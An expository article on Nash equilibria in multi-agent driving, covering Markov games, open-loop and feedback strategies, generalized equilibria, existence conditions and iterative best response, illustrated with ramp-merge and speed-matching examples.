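# Nash equilibria in multi-agent driving: game models and multi-agent reinforcement learning

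## What makes driving among other vehicles a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several people choose. Driving involves such decisions because how quickly and safely a car gets through a merge, a roundabout or a junction without signals depends both on its own path and speed and on what the drivers around it do, and those drivers are also adjusting to the car. Researchers who model human traffic or build automated vehicles therefore use one of the theory's main concepts, the Nash equilibrium. In driving, this is a set of plans, one per driver, such that no driver would gain by changing only their own.

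Two lines of work connect Nash equilibrium to automated driving. In one, a program computes an equilibrium from a mathematical model of the traffic scene. In the other, multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several simulated cars learn by trial and error while sharing a road, and their final policies may or may not form an equilibrium. Both start from the same description of traffic, which a single merge can illustrate.

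### Two cars and one gap

A car on a ramp is about to join a motorway, and another car is travelling in the nearest lane of the main road. If neither changes speed, they will reach the end of the ramp together. The ramp driver can speed up and merge ahead, or slow down and merge behind. Speeding up works well if the main-road driver slows down, and badly if that driver speeds up too. Slowing down works well if the main-road driver keeps the same speed, but if both slow down they will still be side by side, with less ramp left. The main-road driver's best choice likewise depends on what the ramp driver does.

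The two drivers' interests differ but are not opposed, since neither wants a crash. *A Game Theory Based Ramp Merging Strategy for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes main-road drivers as trying to stay safe without giving up speed, while ramp drivers also worry about the distance left before the lane ends, increasingly so as it shrinks. In this literature, "game" means only that each side's result depends on both sides' choices, not that the sides are in a contest.

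Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, put people in almost this situation. Nine pairs of participants sat in the same room, out of each other's sight, and each person controlled one car's acceleration. The experimenters chose starting positions and speeds so that the cars would collide if both drivers kept going. Each pair drove 110 merges, and only 28 of the 990 runs ended in a collision. In most of the others, both drivers acted at the start, typically one accelerating while the other slowed. When neither car had a head start, the left and right cars went first about equally often. The simulator had no steering and no right of way, and a right of way would settle some of these conflicts on a real ramp. Even so, most runs show two drivers jointly avoiding a collision, with no signal between them except the motion of the cars.

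Automated cars have often used a traditional design that Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), in *ALGAMES*, call "predict-then-plan". One module forecasts where the other cars will go, and a second plans a path around those forecasts as if they were fixed. On the ramp, the forecast has the main-road car holding its speed, the planner finds no room, and the automated car brakes. But the main-road driver might have eased off on seeing the ramp car commit, and the forecast ignores this effect of the automated car's own actions. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, reports that this leads to cars that never get to merge or that sit stuck at four-way stops.

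The opposite mistake is to assume that the other driver will fully accommodate whatever the automated car does. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) criticizes planners that treat the human as a pure follower, who takes the car's future path as given and never tries to influence it. Such planners can drive too aggressively. They also require the human to see or guess the car's exact planned path, which is hardly realistic beyond very short stretches of time. The ramp car's plan and its forecast of the main-road driver therefore depend on each other, and game models compute them together.

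### Players, states and dynamics

A player is a road user who makes decisions in the game, usually a vehicle. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) models a merge with nine players: the ramp car, four cars ahead of it in the target lane, and four behind it in that lane.

The state is the list of numbers that describes the scene at one moment. For one car, Yan and Liu use its position along the road $x$, its position across the road $y$, its speed $v$ and its heading $\phi$. The state of the game combines the states of all the cars, so nine cars give 36 numbers. A player's action is the acceleration $u$ and front-wheel steering angle $\delta$ it chooses for one time step.

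The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and everyone's actions into the next state. A common choice for cars is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. With time steps of length $\Delta t$ it reads

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+v_t\cos(\phi_t+\beta_t)\,\Delta t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+v_t\sin(\phi_t+\beta_t)\,\Delta t,$$

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+u_t\,\Delta t,\qquad \phi_{t+1}=\phi_t+\frac{v_t}{l_r}\sin(\beta_t)\,\Delta t,\qquad \beta_t=\arctan\!\Big(\frac{l_r}{l_r+l_f}\tan\delta_t\Big).$$

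Here $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances from the car's centre of mass to its front and rear axles, and $\beta$ is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of mass moves. No other car appears in these equations. Each driver controls one car, and the cars do not physically affect each other until they touch. Before then, they are linked through the drivers' goals.

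The horizon is how far ahead the players look. Fisac and colleagues combine two in one planner, using half a second, in steps of 0.1 seconds, for the car's detailed motion and five seconds, in steps of 0.5 seconds, for its interaction with the other driver. They argue that a crude model of the other driver does little harm over less than a second, but that over several seconds drivers have time to influence each other. A merge needs at least the longer horizon, although the length of the ramp limits it.

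### What each driver is trying to achieve

A player's utility is the number it tries to maximise over the whole interaction. Some papers use a cost to minimise instead, which is the utility with its sign reversed. The utility is usually the sum of the rewards $r_i$ that player $i$ receives at each time step.

Driving rewards have two kinds of ingredient. Own terms depend only on the player's own car, such as keeping near a preferred speed or avoiding harsh braking. Interaction terms depend on at least one other car as well, such as the risk of a collision or the size of the gap at the merge point. Yan and Liu's merging reward has two of each:

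$$r_i=-\omega_1\,(v_i-15)^2-\omega_2\,u_i^2+\omega_3\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{same lane}} r^{\text{follow}}_{ij}+\omega_4\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other lane}} r^{\text{merge}}_{ij}.$$

The weights $\omega$ are constants that the designer sets. The opening term penalises departures from a preferred speed of 15 metres per second, and the squared acceleration stands for discomfort. The same-lane term grows worse as time-to-collision falls, which is the distance between two cars divided by the difference in their speeds; when the speeds nearly match, it uses the distance. The merge term compares arrival times. If $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the times in which cars $i$ and $j$ would reach the merge point at their present speeds, then, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

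$$r^{\text{merge}}_{ij}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{T_iT_j}\,(T_i-T_j)^2}.$$

Two cars that are four and five seconds from the merge point each receive a penalty of about 0.22. If one slows so that they are four and six seconds away, the penalty drops to about 0.05. If they keep the one-second gap until they are one and two seconds away, it rises to about 0.71.

The formula also shows what the two drivers have to settle. The penalty for a tight merge falls on both cars equally, but whoever slows down to widen the gap pays the speed and comfort penalties alone. Each driver would rather the other did it. Utilities of this sort are coupled utilities: they depend on the other players' choices as well as on one's own. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as a function from everybody's strategies to a single number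 for each vehicle,

$$u_i: S_1\times\cdots\times S_N\to\mathbb{R},$$

where $S_j$ is the set of strategies open to vehicle $j$.

Designers can choose which terms to include in a player's utility. Fisac and colleagues mention fuel use and courtesy, and suggest that a designer might penalise a car for making others manoeuvre abruptly. They add that solving a game does not in itself make a car pushier, since its behaviour depends on the objective. Le Cleac'h and colleagues forbid collisions with a constraint on the cars' paths instead of including them in the utility, so the other cars' choices limit what a player may do.

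### Fixed plans and policies

A strategy can take two forms, which differ in what a player knows when acting. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. In an open-loop strategy, a player works out a whole sequence of controls from the starting state $x_1$, so the control at time $t$ is $u_t=\gamma_t(x_1)$, where $\gamma_t$ is the player's rule for that time step. In a feedback strategy, or policy, the player chooses each control from the current state, $u_t=\pi_t(x_t)$. For example, "Brake gently for two seconds, then accelerate to 25 metres per second" is an open-loop strategy, while "Go if the gap ahead is longer than 20 metres, otherwise ease off" is a policy.

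Following a policy instead of a fixed, open-loop sequence of controls lets a driver correct mistakes, and it also changes what the other players can gain. Suppose the main-road driver considers speeding up to close the gap. If the ramp driver is open-loop, this is pointless and dangerous, because the ramp car will carry out its sequence regardless. If the ramp driver follows a policy, speeding up may work, because the ramp driver will see the gap closing and drop back. Mathematically, a player facing open-loop opponents optimises against fixed sequences of controls, while a player facing policies has to account for how the others will react to every state that its own actions bring about.

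Equilibria in open-loop strategies and in policies can produce quite different traffic. Driving is a general-sum game, meaning one player's gain need not be another's loss, and *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) notes that the two equilibria often lead to greatly diverging paths in such games. They agree more closely in zero-sum games, where gains and losses cancel. In a zero-sum game between two players with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they follow the same path whenever each exists and is unique.

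Practical systems can react to events even when they plan with open-loop strategies. Le Cleac'h and colleagues solve for open-loop strategies again whenever new observations arrive, although each plan assumes that the other drivers will stick to theirs. Drivers also see some cars and miss others, and Janani S K and colleagues extend the definitions to players who each observe a different subset of the others.

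### The Markov game

The pieces above fit into one mathematical object, the Markov game. In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought it into machine learning from game theory. It consists of six things, written $(\mathcal N,\mathcal S,\mathcal A,P,r,\gamma)$:

- $\mathcal N$, the players;
- $\mathcal S$, the possible states of the scene;
- $\mathcal A$, the joint actions, one action from each player;
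- $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$ (for cars, this is the vehicle dynamics);
- $r=(r_1,\dots,r_N)$, one reward function per player;
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and actions contain everything relevant to what happens next. Each player $i$ has a policy $\pi_i$, which may assign probabilities to actions instead of picking one outright. The usual models, including the one in *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies* (2026), have the players draw their actions independently, each from its own policy; nobody confers. Player $i$'s utility is then its expected discounted return,

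$$J_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i,2}+\cdots\big],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that player $i$ receives at step $t$. The return is the average, over everything that chance and the policies might produce, of the discounted rewards added up along the way. Some versions stop the sum at a horizon $T$. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yan and Liu use, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Littman suggests reading $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues after each move.

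Vehicle $i$'s return $J_i$ depends on the policies of all $N$ vehicles, so the best way to merge depends on how the others drive. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same return for racing and concludes that cars should train against varied opponents.

With a single player, the Markov game becomes a Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy. Much research on automated driving works in that setting. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, controls one vehicle among $N$ and models the next state as depending on the current state and that vehicle's action, which makes the other cars part of the environment. Littman objects that this requires the other drivers' behaviour to be fixed, which fails as soon as they adapt too. In *Artificial Intelligence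 for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) make the case for single-agent methods, arguing that they are simpler and take less computation to train, and that they match what a real car knows, since it cannot see other drivers' intentions and has to infer them from movement.

Yan and Liu compared two ramp-merging policies, one trained alone among cars that follow a fixed rule for keeping their distance, and one trained by MARL with all nine cars as players. On 100 merges from recordings of a Californian motorway, the policy trained alone collided in 3.6 cases on average and the MARL policy in none. The recorded cars only replay their old movements, so this test is weak evidence about mutual influence. In simulation, neither policy collided with cars that react, and both did about equally badly against cars that hold a constant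 speed, with 15.6 and 15.4 collisions in 500. The steadier difference was in smoothness. On the recorded merges, the MARL policy's average acceleration was 0.71 metres per second squared, against 1.73 for the policy trained alone.

### Two ways to attack the same game

Reinforcement learning improves a policy using rewards collected by acting. The learner starts with a poor policy, runs it, usually in a simulator, and records the states, actions and rewards. It then shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward and repeats the process, often over millions of steps. It must also sometimes try actions that look worse, or it would never discover that some of them are better. In Q-learning, a classic version, the learner estimates the total reward that each action in each state will bring. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it just received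 plus the discounted value of the state it reached. It needs no formula for the transition function $P$ because, as Littman explains, each next state appears in the samples with the probability given by $P$.

Rahmani and colleagues describe the choice of method for a Markov game as one between trial and error and analysis. A game solver takes the analytical approach: it represents the players' utilities and the vehicle dynamics as equations and searches for strategies that satisfy the equilibrium condition. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) uses trial and error, letting the players collect rewards in a simulator and adjusting their policies until they stop improving. The solver returns strategies for the current scene, while MARL returns a policy that covers every scene resembling those in training. However, MARL gives no general guarantee that the players' policies are best responses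 to one another.

Both require someone to specify the utilities first. A designer can do that for an automated car but has to guess for the human in the next lane, since, as Dragan points out, the car and the human do not necessarily know each other's reward functions.

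## When is a set of driving plans a Nash equilibrium?

Driving plans form a Nash equilibrium when each player's plan is a best response to the others', meaning that no alternative would give that player a higher utility while the others keep their plans. In the notation of the Markov game, the policies $(\pi_1^*,\dots,\pi_N^*)$ are an equilibrium if

$$J_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i.$$

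Here $J_i$ is player $i$'s expected discounted return. The star marks equilibrium policies, and $\pi_{-i}^*$ lists the equilibrium policies of every player except $i$. The policy $\pi_i$ is any other policy that player $i$ could follow. The left side is player $i$'s return if it keeps its equilibrium policy, and the right side is its return if it alone switches to $\pi_i$. Papers that work with costs reverse the inequality. The same condition applies to open-loop strategies, with control sequences in place of policies.

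A set of plans is not a Nash equilibrium if any one driver could do better by switching to another plan, however different, while the others keep theirs. For example, a driver who chooses the best speed within a lane is not playing a best response if changing lanes would be better still. Two drivers' plans still form an equilibrium if both would gain by changing together but neither would gain by changing alone.

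### A merge with two choices

Suppose the drivers of the ramp car and the main-road car from before can each only go or yield, and both choose at the same moment. Each cell of the table lists the ramp car's utility first and the main-road car's second.

| | Main-road car goes | Main-road car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp car goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Ramp car yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The numbers are invented, but their order fits a merge. A crash is far worse than any other outcome, and going ahead of a car that yields is best. Yielding to a car that goes is better than both cars yielding, because then they are still side by side.

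Checking every possible change of mind, cell by cell, finds the equilibria:

- Ramp car goes, main-road car yields. The ramp driver would drop from 3 to 0 by yielding, and the main-road driver from 1 to −10 by going. Neither gains, so this is an equilibrium.
- Ramp car yields, main-road car goes. The ramp driver would drop from 1 to −10 by going, and the main-road driver from 3 to 0 by yielding. This is also an equilibrium.
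- Both go. Either driver would rise from −10 to 1 by yielding, so this is not an equilibrium.
- Both yield. Either driver would rise from 0 to 3 by going, so this is not one either.

These two equilibria are pure, meaning that each driver takes one action for certain. In a mixed strategy, a driver chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (2025) applies this distinction to whole trajectories, so a pure strategy is one trajectory and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over trajectories.

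The merge has one mixed equilibrium. Suppose the main-road car goes with probability $p$. The ramp driver then expects

$$\text{going: } -10p+3(1-p)=3-13p,\qquad\qquad \text{yielding: } 1\cdot p+0\cdot(1-p)=p.$$

If one of these were larger, the ramp driver would do best to take that action every time, so mixing can be a best response only when the two are equal. This gives $3-13p=p$, so $p=3/14$, or about 21 per cent. The table is symmetric, so the ramp car goes with the same probability. Both cars go, and crash, with probability $(3/14)^2=9/196$, or about 4.6 per cent. Exactly one goes in about 34 per cent of merges, and both yield in the remaining 62 per cent. Each driver's expected utility is $3/14$, or about 0.21.

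That is less than the 1 that the yielding driver gets in a pure equilibrium, so both drivers do better in a pure equilibrium than in the mixed one. Making the crash worse lowers their expected utility further. With −100 in place of −10, the probability of going falls to 3/104, and crashes happen in fewer than one merge in a thousand. But both cars yield in 94 per cent of merges, and each driver's expected utility falls to about 0.03.

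Few drivers on a ramp choose at random whether to go, so a more natural reading of the mixed equilibrium is that about one driver in five is the type who goes, and nobody can tell in advance who they are.

### Approximate equilibria

Computers rarely find exact equilibria, so researchers often accept an approximate one. A set of policies is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching alone:

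$$J_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } i \text{ and every } \pi_i.$$

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the exact Nash condition. Suppose both drivers in the merge go with probability 0.2, slightly below 3/14. Going is then worth 0.4 and yielding 0.2, so each driver's mixture is worth 0.24. A driver who switched to always going would gain 0.16, so the pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium for any $\varepsilon \ge 0.16$.

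Whether 0.16 is small depends on what the utilities measure. Here they add up quite different things, and 0.16 equals the harm of a 1.6 per cent chance of a crash. If they measured only seconds of delay, 0.16 would be trivial.

In *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) built a planner that uses each car's exploitability, the most that car could reduce its cost by switching plans while the other car's plan stays the same. The planner searches for the pair of plans with the smallest total exploitability. A total of zero means an exact equilibrium. They tested the planner on a Renault Zoé that met a human-driven car at a junction without signals on a closed track.

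Naidja and colleagues compare a trajectory with a random sample of alternatives, because no program can check infinitely many. The largest gain found in the sample may be smaller than the true maximum gain, but never larger. A sampled gain of zero therefore means that no sampled trajectory was better, though a better one may exist outside the sample.

### Threats and reactions

Neither driver in the table sees the other's choice. Now suppose the utilities stay the same, but the ramp driver chooses first and the main-road driver sees that choice before choosing.

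If both drivers use open-loop strategies, the main-road driver ignores what the ramp car does, so both pure equilibria remain. In one, the main-road driver goes and the ramp driver yields.

If the drivers use policies, the main-road driver's policy must specify an action for each of two states. When the ramp car has gone, yielding gives the main-road driver 1 and going gives −10. When the ramp car has yielded, going gives 3 and yielding gives 0. The best policy is therefore to do the opposite of the ramp car. A ramp driver who expects this will go, because going gives 3 and yielding gives 1. These two policies form the only feedback Nash equilibrium.

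The main-road driver could still threaten to go whatever the ramp driver does. If the ramp driver believes the threat, yielding is the best response, and the main-road driver gets a payoff of 3 without having to carry it out. These two policies satisfy the Nash condition when judged only from the start of the merge. But the threat is not credible, because once the ramp car has gone, carrying it out would make the main-road driver crash.

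A feedback Nash equilibrium excludes empty threats because its policies must be an equilibrium from every state and time step onwards, including states the players never reach. An open-loop equilibrium has to hold only from the starting state. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) calls the feedback property strong time consistency. *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020) uses the related game theory term subgame perfection.

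A driver can also influence another car when that car reacts to it. Li and colleagues model two cars on a highway, where the leader wants to bring the follower into a particular lane. The leader is penalized for the follower's distance from that lane and for its own steering and acceleration. The follower is penalized for being out of line with the leader, for leaving its preferred speed and for its own control effort. In an open-loop equilibrium, the leader has no reason to steer or accelerate, because it takes the follower's steering as fixed and any movement would add to its own penalty without moving the follower. In a feedback equilibrium, the leader has a reason to steer towards the lane, because the follower's policy is to follow it.

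*Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (Rowold, Langmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that the open-loop and feedback solutions follow the same path when there is a single car and no disturbances. The difference comes entirely from the other players. Li and colleagues show, in three small games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, that the two paths can be far apart even when there is only one equilibrium of each kind.

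It is less clear whether open-loop or feedback equilibria make a car pushier. In the racing simulation in *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios* (Rowold, 2023), a slower car ahead blocked a faster one in the open-loop solution and moved aside a little in the feedback solution. The later study by Rowold and colleagues found the reverse, with the feedback leader blocking and the open-loop leader letting the faster car through. The two studies used different speeds and some different cost terms, and the cars in the later study replanned as they drove.

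Part of the disagreement may also arise because the game has several equilibria. When Rowold started the open-loop solver from the feedback solution, it stopped immediately and returned that solution. The contrast between blocking and moving aside therefore depends partly on where the solver started.

Many planners use open-loop equilibria anyway, because they are easier to compute. According to Janani S K and colleagues, finding one for linear dynamics and quadratic costs means solving one optimisation problem per player. A feedback equilibrium requires solving nested equilibrium problems, one for each time step.

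### When the rules forbid a collision

In the Go-or-Yield merge, a crash is an outcome that drivers can choose and then regret. A planner can instead rule it out with a constraint, and the matching solution is a generalized Nash equilibrium. Let $\Theta$ be the set of joint plans that respect the vehicle dynamics and the shared safety rules. Given the other players' plans $\theta_{-i}$, player $i$ may choose only from

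$$\Theta_i(\theta_{-i})=\{\theta_i : (\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\in\Theta\}.$$

A joint plan $\theta^*$ in $\Theta$ is a generalized Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

$$J_i(\theta_i^*,\theta_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;J_i(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}^*)\qquad\text{for every } \theta_i \text{ in } \Theta_i(\theta_{-i}^*).$$

The one change from the ordinary condition is that a driver compares the current plan only with plans that are still possible given what the others are doing.

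Käfer, Khalil and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to highway traffic in *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*. Cars in the same lane must keep a minimum gap, and cars side by side in neighbouring lanes may not swap lanes at the same moment. Each car's cost depends only on its own speed, lane, acceleration and lane changes, so the players affect each other only through the safety rules. Le Cleac'h and colleagues note that this distinguishes games for robots from games in economics, where players traditionally affect each other through their utilities.

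In another merge example, a ramp driver and a main-road driver share the constraint that they must reach the merge point at least 2 seconds apart. Both would like to arrive at 5 seconds, and each driver's cost is the square of the difference between 5 and their actual arrival time. Suppose the ramp car arrives at 4 seconds and the main-road car at 6. With the main-road car at 6, the ramp driver can arrive at 4 or earlier, or at 8 or later, and 4 is the closest to 5. With the ramp car at 4, the main-road driver can arrive at 2 or earlier, or at 6 or later, and 6 is the closest. Each driver has a cost of 1 and can't lower it by changing only their own arrival time, so this is a generalized Nash equilibrium.

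But arrivals at 3 and 5 seconds also form an equilibrium, as do arrivals at 5 and 7, every pair in between with a gap of exactly 2 seconds, and all the same pairs with the cars in the opposite order. The constraint produces infinitely many equilibria, which divide the cost differently between the drivers. At 3 and 5 seconds, the ramp driver has a cost of 4 and the main-road driver has a cost of 0.

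The definition is awkward because, if both drivers choose at the same time, nothing physically prevents each from aiming for 5 seconds, which would break the rule. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) raises this objection but sets it aside, following the usual practice of asking only which permitted joint plans satisfy the equilibrium condition. The objection matters more on a road than in theory, because each driver controls only one of the two arrival times.

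### When must an equilibrium exist?

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The Go-or-Yield merge meets these conditions and has three equilibria. A. M. Fink extended the result in 1964 to discounted Markov games with finitely many states and actions.

Some games have an equilibrium only if players can use mixed strategies, meaning they choose between actions at random. Imagine a racing driver choosing whether to pass on the left or the right while the driver ahead chooses which side to block. If they choose the same side, the driver behind would rather switch, and if they choose different sides, the driver ahead would. No pair of definite choices is stable, and the equilibrium is for each to pick a side at random with equal probability. Rowold and colleagues attribute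 their solver's occasional failure to settle to this kind of circular reasoning between drivers. The solver returned to normal operation within a few planning steps. Yan and Liu warn that Markov games may also lack a pure equilibrium, one in which no player randomizes, and they design their driving rewards to create a potential game, which always has one.

Real drivers choose accelerations and steering angles from a continuous range, so Nash's theorem covers them only if a modeller first cuts the range into a finite list of options. For continuous choices the standard result is J. B. Rosen's theorem of 1965 on concave games. It has two main conditions:

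- Each player's utility must be continuous, and concave in that player's own strategy. Concave means that a blend of two plans is worth at least the matching average of their utilities.
- The set of permitted joint plans must be closed, bounded and convex. Convex means that a blend of any two permitted joint plans is also permitted.

If both hold, an equilibrium exists in pure strategies, even when the players share constraints. A stricter form of concavity also makes it unique.

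Collision avoidance breaks the convexity condition. In the arrival-time example, the ramp car may arrive at 4 seconds and the main-road car at 6, or the other way round, but the average of these two plans has both cars arriving at 5 and colliding. A car can also pass a stopped lorry on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths runs through the lorry.

Replacing the constraint with a penalty does not restore Rosen's conditions. The merge term that Yan and Liu use is lowest when two vehicles' arrival times match and rises on either side, so a plan halfway between "ahead" and "behind" is worse than both, and the utility is non-concave. The sines and cosines in the vehicle dynamics add further nonlinearity.

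In practice, non-convexity shows up as jumps in a driver's best response. If the main-road car arrives just after 5 seconds, the ramp driver does best to arrive just after 3 seconds. If the main-road car arrives just before 5 seconds instead, the ramp driver's best response jumps to just before 7. Rosen's assumptions rule out such jumps, and his proof does not work when they occur.

These theorems don't guarantee an equilibrium for games that fail their conditions, but such games may still have one. The arrival-time example has infinitely many. Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria*, point out that non-convexity may leave no equilibrium at some states. Feedback equilibria are calculated backwards from the final time step, so if the calculation fails at one step, the policies at that step and the values at earlier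 steps are undefined.

Mixed strategies could fill some of these gaps, but they are hard to reconcile with a ban on collisions. When two drivers randomise independently, some combinations of their choices will break the ban, such as both going in the mixed equilibrium of the merge. *Mixed Strategy Constraints in Continuous Games* (Krusniak and Laine, 2024) replaces the ban with a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation.

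Most solvers for driving find only a local equilibrium, in which no small change of plan helps any player. This can be much weaker than the full condition. Suppose the ramp driver would like to arrive at 5 seconds and the main-road driver at 8, with the same 2-second gap. If the main-road car arrives at 8 and the ramp car waits until 10, the plans form a local equilibrium. Arriving slightly before 10 would break the gap rule, and arriving later would move the ramp driver further from the preferred time. But the ramp driver could go first and arrive at 5, and both drivers would then get the times they prefer. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) argues that local equilibria are enough for a traffic simulator, which only has to resolve one short conflict after another. That argument is weaker for an automated car, which might wait when it could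 safely have gone first.

### Safety, fairness, efficiency and uniqueness

An equilibrium does not guarantee safety. The mixed equilibrium of the merge sometimes results in a crash, and if a designer valued a crash at 2 instead of −10, both cars going would also be an equilibrium. Even with sensible utilities, each plan is a best response only to the plans the equilibrium assigns to the other players.

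In racing simulations by Rowold and colleagues, cars collided more often when they planned with different kinds of equilibrium. A car travelling at 30 metres per second started 50 metres ahead of one travelling at 40, and each pairing of planners raced 260 times. When both cars used open-loop equilibria, or both used feedback equilibria, they never collided. When the leader used the open-loop kind and the follower the feedback kind, they collided in 10.6 per cent of races, about as often as two predict-then-plan cars (10.8 per cent). With the kinds reversed, they collided in 1.9 per cent. When the follower put ten times as much weight on avoiding collisions as the leader did, neither mismatched pairing collided in more than 0.4 per cent of races.

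A Nash equilibrium can be unfair, because the condition compares each driver's utility only with what that driver could get by switching, not with other drivers' utilities. In the Go-or-Yield merge, one driver gets 3 and the other gets 1. Even if the same driver yields every morning for a year, each morning's outcome is an equilibrium.

An equilibrium also doesn't have to be efficient. For example, commuters might choose between a motorway that always takes 60 minutes and a short cut that takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of commuters using it. If everyone takes the short cut, everyone needs 60 minutes, and nobody gains by moving to the motorway. If half of them moved, they would still need 60 minutes, but the rest would need only 30. That split is better but is not an equilibrium, because each driver on the motorway would rather switch back. *Traffic jams and driver behavior archetypes*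 (2025) describes this loss of efficiency as the price of anarchy.

Finally, there may be more than one equilibrium. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions*, different equilibria correspond to different passing orders or decisions to yield, and the solver's result depends on its starting guess and parameters. Real drivers face this problem of equilibrium selection without a shared solver. If the ramp driver follows an equilibrium in which the ramp car goes first, while the main-road driver follows one in which the main-road car goes first, they crash even though each is using an equilibrium strategy.

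## How do best responses lead to an equilibrium, and when do they fail to?

Checking every cell of a table finds the equilibria of the Go-or-Yield merge, but a driver who chooses speeds and paths has far too many plans to list. In iterative best response, one driver instead finds a best response to the other's current plan, the other responds to that, and they continue until neither would change. This procedure can settle within a few rounds, but it can also cycle forever or move away from an equilibrium.

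### The best-response map

Given the other drivers' plans $s_{-i}$, driver $i$'s best responses are the plans with the lowest cost:

$$BR_i(s_{-i})=\arg\min_{s_i} J_i(s_i,s_{-i}).$$

From here on, $J_i$ is a cost, so lower is better. The best-response map takes a plan for every driver and returns each driver's best response to the others. Naidja and colleagues write this map for one automated car and one human driver. A set of plans is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a fixed point of the map, meaning that the map can return it unchanged ($s^*\in BR(s^*)$). Nash proved in 1950 that the map must have a fixed point when players may randomise.

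Best responses can fail to lead drivers to an equilibrium even when one exists. In the Go-or-Yield merge, the best response to "go" is "yield" and the best response to "yield" is "go". If both drivers start by going and always respond at the same moment, they both yield, then both go, and keep alternating. If they take turns, the first to respond yields and the other keeps going, so they reach an equilibrium after one step. The order of the turns therefore decides who goes through the merge first.

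### Two drivers matching speeds

A continuous example shows the process in more detail. Two drivers in neighbouring lanes choose speeds $x_1$ and $x_2$, in metres per second. Driver $i$ prefers the speed $d_i$ and also cares about the difference between the two speeds:

$$J_i=(x_i-d_i)^2+k_i\,(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $x_i$ to zero gives the best response,

$$x_i=\frac{d_i+k_i x_j}{1+k_i}.$$

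Let $d_1=20$, $d_2=30$ and $k_1=k_2=1$, so both drivers want to match speeds. The best responses are $x_1=10+0.5x_2$ and $x_2=15+0.5x_1$. Substituting the second into the first gives $0.75x_1=17.5$, so the only equilibrium is $x_1\approx 23.3$ and $x_2\approx 26.7$.

Taking turns leads there quickly. Driver 1 moves first in each round:

| Round | Driver 1's speed | Driver 2's speed |
|---|---|---|
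| Start | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | 25 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 23.75 | 26.88 |
| 3 | 23.44 | 26.72 |

After the first round, each round cuts the distance to the equilibrium to a quarter, because each driver moves half as far as the other just did and there are two moves in a round.

Both drivers would have lower costs at speeds of 24 and 26 than at the equilibrium. At the equilibrium, each driver's cost is $3.33^2$ for missing the preferred speed plus $3.33^2$ for the mismatch, about 22.2, which makes a total of 44.4. At 24 and 26, each driver's cost is 20, and the total of 40 is the lowest possible. But if driver 2 holds 26, driver 1 can cut their own cost from 20 to 18 by slowing to 23, and driver 2 can likewise cut theirs by speeding up if driver 1 holds 24. Moving closer to the other driver's speed also lowers the other's cost, but each driver minimizes only their own.

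### When taking turns diverges

Now change one number. Let $k_1=1$ as before but $k_2=-0.8$, so driver 1 still wants to match speeds while driver 2 wants to drive at a different speed, perhaps to avoid sitting beside the other car. Driver 2's best response becomes

$$x_2=\frac{30-0.8x_1}{0.2}=150-4x_1.$$

The two best responses still cross once, at $x_1\approx 28.3$ and $x_2\approx 36.7$, where neither driver would gain by changing speed alone. But if driver 2 starts at 37, a third of a metre per second above the equilibrium, and the drivers take turns responding, driver 2's speed goes to 36, 38, 34, 42, 26, 58 and then −6, which means reversing. In each round, driver 2's speed moves to the other side of the equilibrium and ends up twice as far from it.

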